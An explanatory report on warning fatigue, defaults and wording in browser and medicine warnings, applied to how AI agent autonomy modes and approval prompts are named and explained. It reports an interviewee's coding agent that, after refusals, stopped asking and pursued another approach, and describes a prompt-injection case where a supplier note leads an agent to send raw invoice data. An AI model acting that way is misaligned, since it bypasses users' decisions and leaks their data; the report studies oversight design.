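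According to *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015), users need to know where the threat comes from and what it affects to choose well. (SSL is an older name for the encryption.) The threat comes from the network, not the site, and it affects the user's data on that site, not the files on their computer. Users also need to know that a false alarm is less likely on a bank's site, because banks tend to look after their certificates. Yet in earlier research, some people thought they could ignore the warning at a bank because banks have good security.

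The psychologist Michael Wogalter divides people's response to a warning into stages. They have to notice the warning, keep looking long enough to read it, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to follow it, and then act. A warning can fail at any stage, and each failure needs a different remedy. The user who approved dedupe.py noticed and read the prompt, but couldn't tell from a file name what the script would do. Clearer text might have helped that user, but it wouldn't help someone who clicks before reading.

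### Why Chrome users clicked through twice as often

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how often people clicked through security warnings, using more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox in mid-2013. They covered warnings about certificates, sites that spread malicious software, and phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords.

| Warning | Clicked through in Chrome | Clicked through in Firefox |
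|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 70.2% | 33.0% |
| Malicious software | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| Phishing | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Both browsers have since changed their warnings, but the figures corrected the common belief, drawn from laboratory studies, that people ignore nearly all warnings. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The testers in Anthropic's study may also have behaved differently than they would outside a test.

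Several differences could explain why people got past Chrome's certificate warning more often than Firefox's. Firefox's warning showed a policeman, had "untrusted" in its title, and took three clicks to get past instead of one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the clicks mattered much, because Chrome's other two warnings took more clicks than Firefox's and people still got past them more often. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so more of the warnings that people could get past were for sites where they had less to lose. That could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers.

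Firefox also remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Their click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten), although they behaved identically. Approval rates for agents have the same weakness. If a Claude Code user writes a rule that allows a routine command, those easy approvals drop out of the count, so the user's approval rate may fall even if they read requests no more carefully.

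Differences between users probably explain only a few percentage points of the gap in click-through rates, but they matter for agents, which many programmers use. Linux users, who tend to be technically skilled, clicked through Firefox's phishing warning 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing.

Felt and colleagues report a later experiment in which Google showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. Of these users, 44% turned back, compared with about 30% of those who saw Chrome's own warning. Design therefore accounted for a third to a half of the gap between the two browsers.

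Firefox's box for remembering an exception was ticked by default, like Cursor's "Enable Auto-review", and users unticked it 21.3% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many would have ticked an empty box. Users also rarely looked for more information. They clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings and did not open "Technical Details" on any of almost 11,000 Firefox warnings. Probably very few people will learn the important facts from a notice that puts them behind a link, as Claude Code's notice about auto mode does.

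### Better behaviour without better understanding

Felt and colleagues tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. Chrome's existing heading was "The site's security certificate is not trusted!", and the text below it mentioned operating systems and security credentials. They replaced the heading with "Your connection is not private" and the text with one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. This lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

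Researchers tested the wording of browser security warnings with 7,537 one-question surveys, which readers answered to get past a website's paywall. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or put malicious software on the computer. The correct answer, that a hacker might read the email, was chosen by 37.7% of those who saw Chrome's old text and 49.2% of those who saw the new text, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Readers who saw the Firefox, Safari or Internet Explorer text did no better than those who saw Chrome's old one. Every group saw a warning, so it is unclear whether the old wording caused the mistake or just failed to correct it.

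The new text did not improve people's understanding of which data was at risk. When the warning concerned a bank's website, 18% correctly chose bank statements, the same as with the old text. About two-thirds overestimated the danger, thinking that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

The team also changed the warning's appearance, which had made the two choices look equally important. The new design had a bright blue button for going back and hid the link for continuing until users clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, because it promotes one choice visually. They randomly assigned versions of the warning to users of Chrome's test releases and measured how often people turned back.

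| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | 30.9% | Not tested |
| New text | 32.1% | 58.3% |

This experiment comes close to separating the effect of text from that of design, whereas Singer and Jenness could not separate the effect of a car system's name from that of the materials around it. The new text alone made a difference of 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Adding the new design raised the figure by another 26 points. The text may still have contributed to that increase, since nobody tested the old text in the new design. The blue button and the hidden link also changed together, so the experiment can't show which had the larger effect.

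After Google released the new warning to everyone in August 2014, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% around the end of the year. Design may have mattered so much more than text because people respond to warnings quickly. Chrome users had answered half of the earlier certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds, which is enough time to see a blue button but hardly enough to consider a paragraph.

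Behaviour can therefore improve while understanding stays poor, but that is different from calibration. Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings involved real attacks. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 did, and that the new design made people more likely to turn back by the same amount whether the attack was real or not. They would avoid about six attacks instead of three, but they would also abandon 577 harmless visits instead of 306, and they would still be unable to tell the two apart.

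For a browser that may be a reasonable trade-off, because users usually lose little by turning back. But it depends on the designer knowing which choice is better. Google changed its recommended preset for Antigravity within six months, and a bright button would have led more people to choose whichever preset Google favoured at the time, whether or not it suited them. Designs that steer choices this way can also be used to manipulate people, as the dispute over Cursor's ticked box showed.

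### How quickly attention fades

Even a good warning loses some of its effect with repetition. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to show that the visual system's response to a warning fell sharply by the second time people saw it. An earlier scanning study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues also found a decline for pictures of ordinary software, but a steeper one for security warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

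In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed the process for longer. On five consecutive days, they scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes as they looked at 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with an added symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning shake or grow.

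Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the average fell by about 0.25 with each repeat, or roughly 0.76 over the four viewings, and it rose by 0.37 after a night without warnings. Participants regained about half of the lost attention overnight, so their attention started each day a little lower than the day before. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

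To find out whether this affects decisions, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to install and rate three apps from it every weekday for three weeks, on their own Android phones. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to refuse any app with one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and used a quiz to check that they knew all four. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average.

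| Warning's appearance | Dangerous apps refused at the start | Dangerous apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

At the end, the students still rated their concern about the four dangerous permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Unlike in the Chrome experiment, where behaviour improved without understanding, the students' behaviour got worse even though they still understood what was dangerous.

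Inattention may not be the only reason students installed dangerous apps. Nothing bad happened when they did, so they may have stopped believing in the danger, and refusing an app meant finding another one to rate. But both groups had those experiences, so these reasons can't easily explain why the group with changing warnings refused many more dangerous apps. Changing the look of warnings is less certain to work for agents. A new look can keep users' attention for weeks at five warnings a day, but an agent can produce hundreds of prompts in one session. The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

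Habituation can also spread from one message to another. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in an early version of *The Fog of Warnings*, paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Participants had to dismiss a routine notification after each picture, and at some point a security warning appeared in its place. Those who saw the warning after 14 notifications paid less attention to it and were less likely to heed it than those who saw it straight away. The effect was stronger when the warning looked like the notifications. To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning, and responses to the duck did not fade in the same way.

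The full version of *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports the same pattern in two field experiments and a brain-scanning study. It also found that people heeded warnings more when they looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different response. This is a problem for approval prompts that look the same whether the agent wants to run a test or delete a folder, because a user who has approved 50 tests may approve the deletion out of habit.

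The timing of a warning also affects whether people heed it. BYU's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016) describes research with Google's Chrome engineers in which up to 90% of people ignored a security message that interrupted them at a bad moment, such as while they were typing. An agent asks for approval when it reaches a risky step, and by then its user may well be busy with something else.

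### Why false alarms make it worse

People pay less attention to a warning when they see it repeatedly, and they believe it less when it is often a false alarm. If only one certificate warning in 500 involves an attack, a person who ignores them all will be right 499 times and will learn that the warnings don't matter. Changing the warning's appearance may get them to notice it again, but it gives them no reason to believe it.

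Akhawe and Felt found signs of this fatigue in Chrome. At the time, Chrome's certificate warning named the specific fault, and people responded differently depending on the fault.

| Fault in the certificate | Share of warnings | Clicked through | Time in which about half had responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
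| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People dismissed the most common warning, for an unrecognised certificate issuer, most often and fastest. They may have had reasons other than how common it was. A site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises people on a site that used to work.

Browser makers can reduce false alarms, but justified security changes sometimes create new ones. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on an older type of key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Visitors to sites still using those certificates will see a full-page warning. Many of these warnings will be false alarms, caused by site owners missing the deadline rather than by attacks.

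Approval prompts for harmless commands can lead users to ignore later ones, as false alarms can, although such a prompt is only a question and so not strictly a false alarm.

### A misread lock and an earlier warning

For years, browsers showed a lock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. The lock was accurate, but many people took it to mean that the site itself was trustworthy. Phishing sites can have encrypted connections too, so a fake bank site could show the same lock as the real one. Other people didn't notice the lock at all. In an eye-tracking study that Akhawe and Felt describe, none of the 16 participants looked at it while browsing normally.

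In September 2023, Google replaced Chrome's lock icon with a neutral one that resembles sliders and opens the site's settings. Google had reported that only 11% of participants in its research understood precisely what the lock meant. By then nearly all pages loaded over encrypted connections, so the lock rarely distinguished one site from another. Like the word "private", it described a real protection without telling people what it protected them from. Google could remove the lock without making users less safe, because Chrome still warned them about unencrypted pages.

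Those warnings have since become stronger. Chrome used to load unencrypted pages and show "Not Secure" beside the address. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would instead ask users before first opening any public site without encryption. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reported that this was on by default for all users. It explained that people can overlook the old label, which appeared only after the connection had exposed their data. The new screen explains that attackers could see or change what the user sends and receives, and offers the buttons "Continue to site" and "Return".

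Google also limited how often Chrome shows the warning. Chrome doesn't ask again about a site unless the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks, and by default it exempts addresses on a local network, such as a home router's settings page. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quotes early figures from Google showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more.

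Google could interrupt people with a full-page warning about unencrypted connections because these had become rare. According to Thompson and colleagues, encrypted connections rose from 30–45% of page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. In 2015 the warning would have appeared constantly, and people would have learned to dismiss it. A sandbox can similarly make an agent's prompts rarer, as in Antigravity's Default preset. Google's figures show how seldom the warning appears, but not how many people turn back or whether those who continue understand the risk.

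### One visit or thousands of actions

A browser warning concerns one site that the user is trying to open, while a permission mode covers future actions that are not yet known. Suppose each action independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. Approving one action carries a 0.01% risk, but turning on a mode that lets 5,000 actions run carries about a 39% risk that at least one causes serious harm (1 − 0.9999^5,000). A label such as "mistakes are rare" would be true in both cases, but it could give the user who turns on the mode a false sense of safety.

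The browser evidence applies more directly to approval prompts than to the names of modes. The closest browser equivalent to a mode is Firefox's remembered exception, which covered only one certificate on one site. A user who turns on a bypass mode approves in advance every command the agent may run, including any that an attacker plants in a file the agent reads.

Habituation also affects mode names differently from browser warnings. A user may choose a mode once and then see its name in a corner of the screen for months, so the name is more like the browser's lock icon than a warning that interrupts. The adherence figures for browser warnings don't apply to modes either. Chrome's designers could count every user who left a flagged page as a success because leaving was nearly always the safe choice, but switching from auto mode to manual approval can make a user less safe.

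## Experiments on how people judge and supervise AI systems

The research on cars, cigarettes and browsers did not study people supervising AI agents, but later experiments have asked people to judge AI systems or approve an agent's actions. Most of these were run in 2025 and 2026, and nearly all varied how the agent worked rather than what its settings were called. An older pair of experiments tested the effect of wording alone.

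### One system under ten names

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions. The terms included "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence" and "robot". With no other information about the system, participants rated it on several five-point scales.

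The choice of term alone explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how capable it seemed and 14% in how controllable it seemed. Controllability matters most for agents. People rated a "computer program" as more controllable (3.91) than "artificial intelligence" (3.52). This gap of about 0.6 standard deviations is about as large as the average framing effect in problems like Tversky and Kahneman's.

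However, the ten terms don't mean the same thing, so someone who thinks people can control a computer program more easily than artificial intelligence may be right about the typical case. The second experiment, with 622 participants, reduced this problem by telling them what the system did. It made a decision "autonomously without human intervention", either assigning maintenance work to an employee called Chris or evaluating Chris's performance from recorded calls. Only the term for the system varied, and one group read about a human manager instead. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

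| Who or what decides | Evaluating performance | Assigning maintenance work |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the task was evaluating performance, people trusted an "algorithm" about half a standard deviation more than "artificial intelligence", and trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" about one standard deviation more than "artificial intelligence". But they trusted the statistical model least for assigning maintenance work, so none of the terms was reassuring in general. The task also affected trust more than the term did. People trusted "artificial intelligence" twice as much to assign work as to evaluate it.

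The choice of term can determine whether researchers reproduce an earlier result. Lee found no reliable difference between people's trust in a human manager and their trust in an algorithm that assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four terms, including Lee's "algorithm", people trusted the manager more.

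Some judgements did not depend on the term. In the first experiment, participants rated how well the system would do compared with a human on 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and the terms made no reliable difference. In the second, the terms did not affect ratings of whether the procedure was just. Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare a system with a human, they may think of every term as "not a human". If so, a company testing a mode's name could miss the name's effect by asking whether the agent is safer than doing the job by hand.

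The researchers also excluded anyone who could not recall the term they had seen, so the results come from people who had noticed it. Users who click through a setup screen may not notice a mode's name. And these terms refer to the kind of machine that is deciding, while a mode's name is supposed to indicate what the agent may do.

### An agent that asked only about sensitive messages

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied what the agent did. The researchers asked 450 Americans for real personal information, including things they didn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for the participants in a simulated group chat.

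One group had to approve or edit every message before the agent sent it, and another could only watch. For the third group, the agent sent most messages itself but stopped for approval when a separate model detected possibly sensitive information, a setup the researchers call risk-contingent autonomy. The researchers also varied whether the agent could use all of the personal information, only what the participant was willing to share, or none.

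People with the risk-contingent agent reported less concern about privacy (0.79 points lower) and more trust (0.49 points higher) than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they made fewer decisions. People who approved every message did not differ reliably in concern or trust from people who could only watch, perhaps because the constant prompts felt like a chore.

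Participants' concern depended more on what information the agent could use (its reach) than on who checked its messages. Concern was 2.07 points lower when the agent had no personal information than when it had all of it, and 1.39 points lower when it had only what participants were willing to share.

People felt safer with the risk-contingent agent, but the study provides little evidence that it made them better at noticing leaks. Among participants whose agent had all their information, 68% of those with the risk-contingent agent noticed that it had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. With about 50 people in each group, the difference between the first two figures is three people, which could easily be chance. The detector also missed about one in six messages containing sensitive information.

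The experiment also does not isolate the effect of a label, because participants read an accurate description of their agent before using it, and that description changed along with the agent's behaviour.

### Rules that left the decision for later

In Yan's simulated day, seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who set rules in advance blocked fewer of those seven than people who approved each action separately. A third group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task.

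The people with rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
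| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the people who blocked more excess actions were not simply refusing everything. After correction for multiple comparisons, the group with its own rules still differed reliably from the group whose approval was needed for each action, but not from the group with the automated reviewer. Yan had also added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment ended. Without them, the gap between the rules group and the each-action approval group was slightly larger, at 25 points.

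The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. "Ask" leaves the decision until a prompt appears, even though it sounds like the careful middle option. Every action in the simulated day that used private information was excess, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it for that category, while 23 chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they couldn't have known what would come up. But when the prompts appeared, they approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages.

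The approval rate was high partly because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, so those who did see prompts were more inclined to agree. But this can't explain the overall result. Even counting the actions their rules blocked, people in this group let through 148 of 245 excess actions (60%), compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment compared whole designs, so it can't identify the cause.

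The automated reviewer passed every excess action to the user, and users approved 46% of them. In Anthropic's tester study, by contrast, the reviewer could block a command itself. A product could accurately call either design "Auto-review", although the reviewer is the final check in Anthropic's study and only decides when to ask the user in the other.

### Showing what an action adds up to

Approval prompts usually describe one action, but harm can come from a series of actions that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient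 and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives no reason to refuse. The request to run dedupe.py had the same weakness.

Eighty volunteers saw requests like this one, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Each person made 12 decisions using one of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's actions.

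The fourth interface contained the same facts as the third but connected them. For the invoice request, a sentence above the buttons stated that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. This wasn't labeled a violation, so participants still had to compare it with the instruction. They could open the log entries the sentence was based on.

The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for d′, which measures how well people tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

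| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.5 |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.6 |
| Instruction and stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.8 |

With more information, people refused slightly more legitimate requests but many more harmful ones. The rise in d′ suggests they became better at judging the requests, not just more cautious. Comprehension scores also improved, from 57.1% with the short description to 81.7% with the stated consequence.

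Most of the fall in harmful approvals came from adding information. Connecting the facts in one sentence seems to have helped further, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the stated consequence than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

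Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on prompts that state the consequence and 27 minutes on prompts with the short description. Few users would keep spending that much time, especially since harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary work than in this experiment. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the paper does not state whether the researchers assigned them to interfaces at random.

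A product also needs software that works out the consequence correctly. In a separate test without human reviewers, the researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. When the monitor blocked actions itself, the number of attacked runs in which one agent did something harmful fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Reviewers with the best interface still approved about a quarter of harmful requests, but they judged different cases, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, where software can recognise a violation reliably, blocking it looks safer than describing it to a user.

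### What people say about risk and what they do

Software practitioners can explain which permission requests deserve care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Respondents were more willing to grant a permission if it was read-only (98.1%) or applied in an isolated environment (82.2%). More than half said they would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%).

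These are good rules, but users have to recognise when a request falls under them, and a name may not be enough to tell them, as with dedupe.py. About a third of respondents said they skim requests, 31.8% said they check the file that the request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

Of the 115 participants, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did. Yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, and almost half of the 18 people interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Users of a mode named after asking for approval face the same uncertainty, because the name doesn't show whether a refusal covers one command or the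 whole plan.

People also sometimes approve actions they had said an agent should never take. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether the agent should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group who had answered "never" later received a prompt for that same action, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details. But a company that used the earlier answers to predict what these people would block would often have been wrong.

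Experienced developers show a similar gap between knowing about security risks and acting on them. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched them write code with an AI assistant. None put security requirements in their first prompt, even though some had just explained the relevant weaknesses. They trusted the assistant's routine code and its security-critical code about equally. Some had started restricting their agents' permissions on their own, so developers may manage risk better when they set limits than when they have to remember the risk during a task.

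In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks and rated each one on five-point scales. They regretted something the agent had done even when they thought it had done it well.

| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
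| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One had explicitly told the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to review it. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the work is acceptable but the user would not have authorised the action. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them.

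The researchers had rated the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet students were comfortable with it, probably because the agent only gave advice and they could verify it. Students seem to have cared most about an action that reached another person and that they could not undo, but the evidence is limited because only one task, the email, involved such an action. They also rated the email as less successful than the other results, which could explain some of the lower trust. Students gave their ratings afterwards, whereas a user choosing a mode has to foresee that the agent might send something without showing it to them first.

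*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people delegated before they knew the outcome. The study gave 73 students 16 tasks on a website built for it, such as finding a post, editing a profile or deleting a user. Fifty of the students could do each task themselves or hand it to an AI assistant. These students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task for both deleting and reading, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating, and the differences could be due to chance. If they had matched delegation to risk, they would have used the assistant least for deletions. About half of the variation in use of the assistant came from differences between people.

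The researchers treat the result as inconclusive. A message count doesn't measure how carefully the students delegated, and some may have used the assistant just as often for deletions but checked its work more closely. The students also had little to lose on a website built for a study. The result is still a reason for companies not to assume that users will switch to a stricter mode before a dangerous task.

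### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned an agent's users to different names, defaults or setup texts for the same autonomy mode and then measured how well they judged its risk.

The study by Dizon and colleagues comes closest to a test of setup text. Two groups of 25 students used the same website and assistant, but the researchers told one group to rely on the assistant as much as possible. That group averaged 5.7 clicks, against 8.1 in the other, and opened fewer pages, although it delegated only modestly more. A single instruction can therefore change how people work with an agent, but the researchers assigned students to groups in rotation instead of at random and didn't measure what students thought could go wrong.

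Dizon and colleagues also argue that if an explicit instruction can't get everyone to delegate, a default won't either. That doesn't follow, because a person has to act on an instruction again for every task, while a default applies to everyone who does nothing.

The experiments by Langer and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of names, because they changed only a term and assigned it at random. But participants rated imaginary systems and did not supervise an agent. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) compared a hypothetical assistant that had autonomy with one that did not, and measured how threatened people felt by AI. A user can feel threatened by AI in general without knowing which files a particular mode lets an agent delete.

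Researchers could adapt Yan's simulated day to fill the gap. Every participant would have the same automated reviewer, but half would see it called "Auto" and half would see a name that mentions the second model. The researchers would count the excess actions blocked and the necessary actions completed, and ask participants what they thought the agent could do without approval. If results varied as much between people as in the original experiment, detecting a five-point difference in excess actions blocked would take roughly 400 people per name. Paying each participant $10, as Yan did, would cost about $8,000.

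## How to name, default and explain autonomy modes

Companies have to decide what to put on a setup screen before anyone runs the missing experiment. The existing evidence favours six rules. In the table, "direct" means the evidence comes from people who used or supervised AI agents, and "another field" means it comes from cars, browsers or medicines. "Reasoning" means the rule follows from how the modes work, but nobody has tested it.

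| Rule | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name who checks the agent's actions and what it can reach | Reasoning; another field for the text beside the name | Longer labels |
| Use one name everywhere | Reasoning | Users have to learn new names |
| State the worst plausible consequence and whether the user can undo it | Direct, but only for approval prompts | More reading, and fewer people adopting the mode |
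| Give limits the same prominence as benefits | Another field | Fewer people adopting the mode |
| Change a user's mode only through a separate, unticked choice | Another field | Some users stay in a mode that protects them less |
| Save interruptions for rare, serious actions | Direct, and another field | Users never see what the reviewer wrongly allows |

### Applying the rules

There is a precedent for naming modes after who checks the agent's work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. But the paper treats autonomy as separate from the agent's environment, so "observer" would describe someone watching an agent in a sandbox as well as someone watching one with access to their bank account. A mode's name therefore needs a second part that describes what the agent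 can access. Nobody has tested two-part names, but research on private browsing shows that one plain sentence can reduce misunderstanding. Of the people who saw Brave's warning about employers, 13.5% got that point wrong, compared with 50.0% of those whose notice left it out.

A mode's name also has to be accurate for every action the mode covers. Michael and Roesner found that Claude's chatbot sometimes used an automated reviewer under "Needs approval" without telling the user, while Codex lists its automated reviewer as a separate setting that is off by default.

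Using one name everywhere means using it in the menu, the settings file, the command line and the help pages. OpenAI has four names for much the same Codex mode, and people who choose from the menu see the mildest one. Switching to a single name causes little disruption if the old command keeps working and prints the new name.

The rule about consequences has some direct support. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 24.2% of harmful requests when the prompt stated the consequence, compared with 55.0% when it gave a short description. They also found the longer prompt more tiring, with an average score of 43.0 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the short one. But a mode covers thousands of actions that nobody can list in advance, rather than the single action a prompt describes. The "worst plausible" consequence therefore has to mean what one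 mistaken command could do within the mode's reach, such as deleting every file in the folder.

Whether the user can undo the damage matters as much as its size. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings for actions they can't undo. The students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues likewise cared far more about confirming an email than a file search.

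Giving limits the same prominence as benefits means putting both on the same screen, in the same type size and tone. After the upbeat introduction to a driver assistance system, 56% of drivers were wrong about whether it monitored the lanes beside them, compared with 16% after the cautious one. A comparison can also hide a limit. Anthropic accurately introduced auto mode as "a middle path" with less risk than skipping all permissions, the riskiest option, but left out how it compares with careful approval by hand. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* suggests giving the bad outcome first and then restating it once as the good one, as in 2 deaths and 998 survivors per 1,000 people. Participants liked seeing only the number of survivors, but may have understood the figures less well that way.

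A separate, unticked box protects users who chose their mode on purpose. Defaults shift many people's choices, by about 27 percentage points on average, though researchers dispute the size of the effect. Cursor's staff conceded that their pre-ticked box wasn't clear enough about consent. New users haven't chosen a mode yet, so a company can reasonably start them in the one it believes is safest. Codex, for example, checks for version control to pick the starting mode.

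The last rule is to treat users' attention as limited. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that people whose agent asked only about possibly sensitive messages felt more in control than people who approved every message. Claude Code interrupts when something seems to be going wrong. According to Anthropic, its auto mode returns to manual approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

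### Words or numbers?

Setup text may also have to convey how likely a mistake is, and writers may be tempted to use a word like "rare". Medicine leaflets have used such words for decades. In 1998 the European Commission gave each one a range, so that "common" means at least 1 in 100 patients but fewer than 1 in 10. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 120 patients taking statins estimated the chance of a side effect from either the word or the number.

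| Word | Official range | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" thought it was at least 180 times as likely as the official range for that word allows. Patients who read the number gave much more accurate estimates, although they still guessed too high.

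*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials and found the same effect. In all but one of the comparisons, words led to significantly higher estimates than numbers. People who saw numbers were also more willing to take the medicine. The trials came from only two groups of British researchers, and most participants had to imagine that they were ill. Putting the word beside the number doesn't fix the problem. In a trial with 339 people that Yang and colleagues describe, it raised estimates for every side effect, four of them significantly.

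If the same holds for agents, "mistakes are rare" may worry people more than the true figure would, and a company could gain users by giving the figure instead. But a leaflet warns people about a drug, while setup text usually promotes a mode, so readers may take "rare" as reassurance. Nobody has tested this, so a company that writes "rare" can't know what risk its users have in mind.

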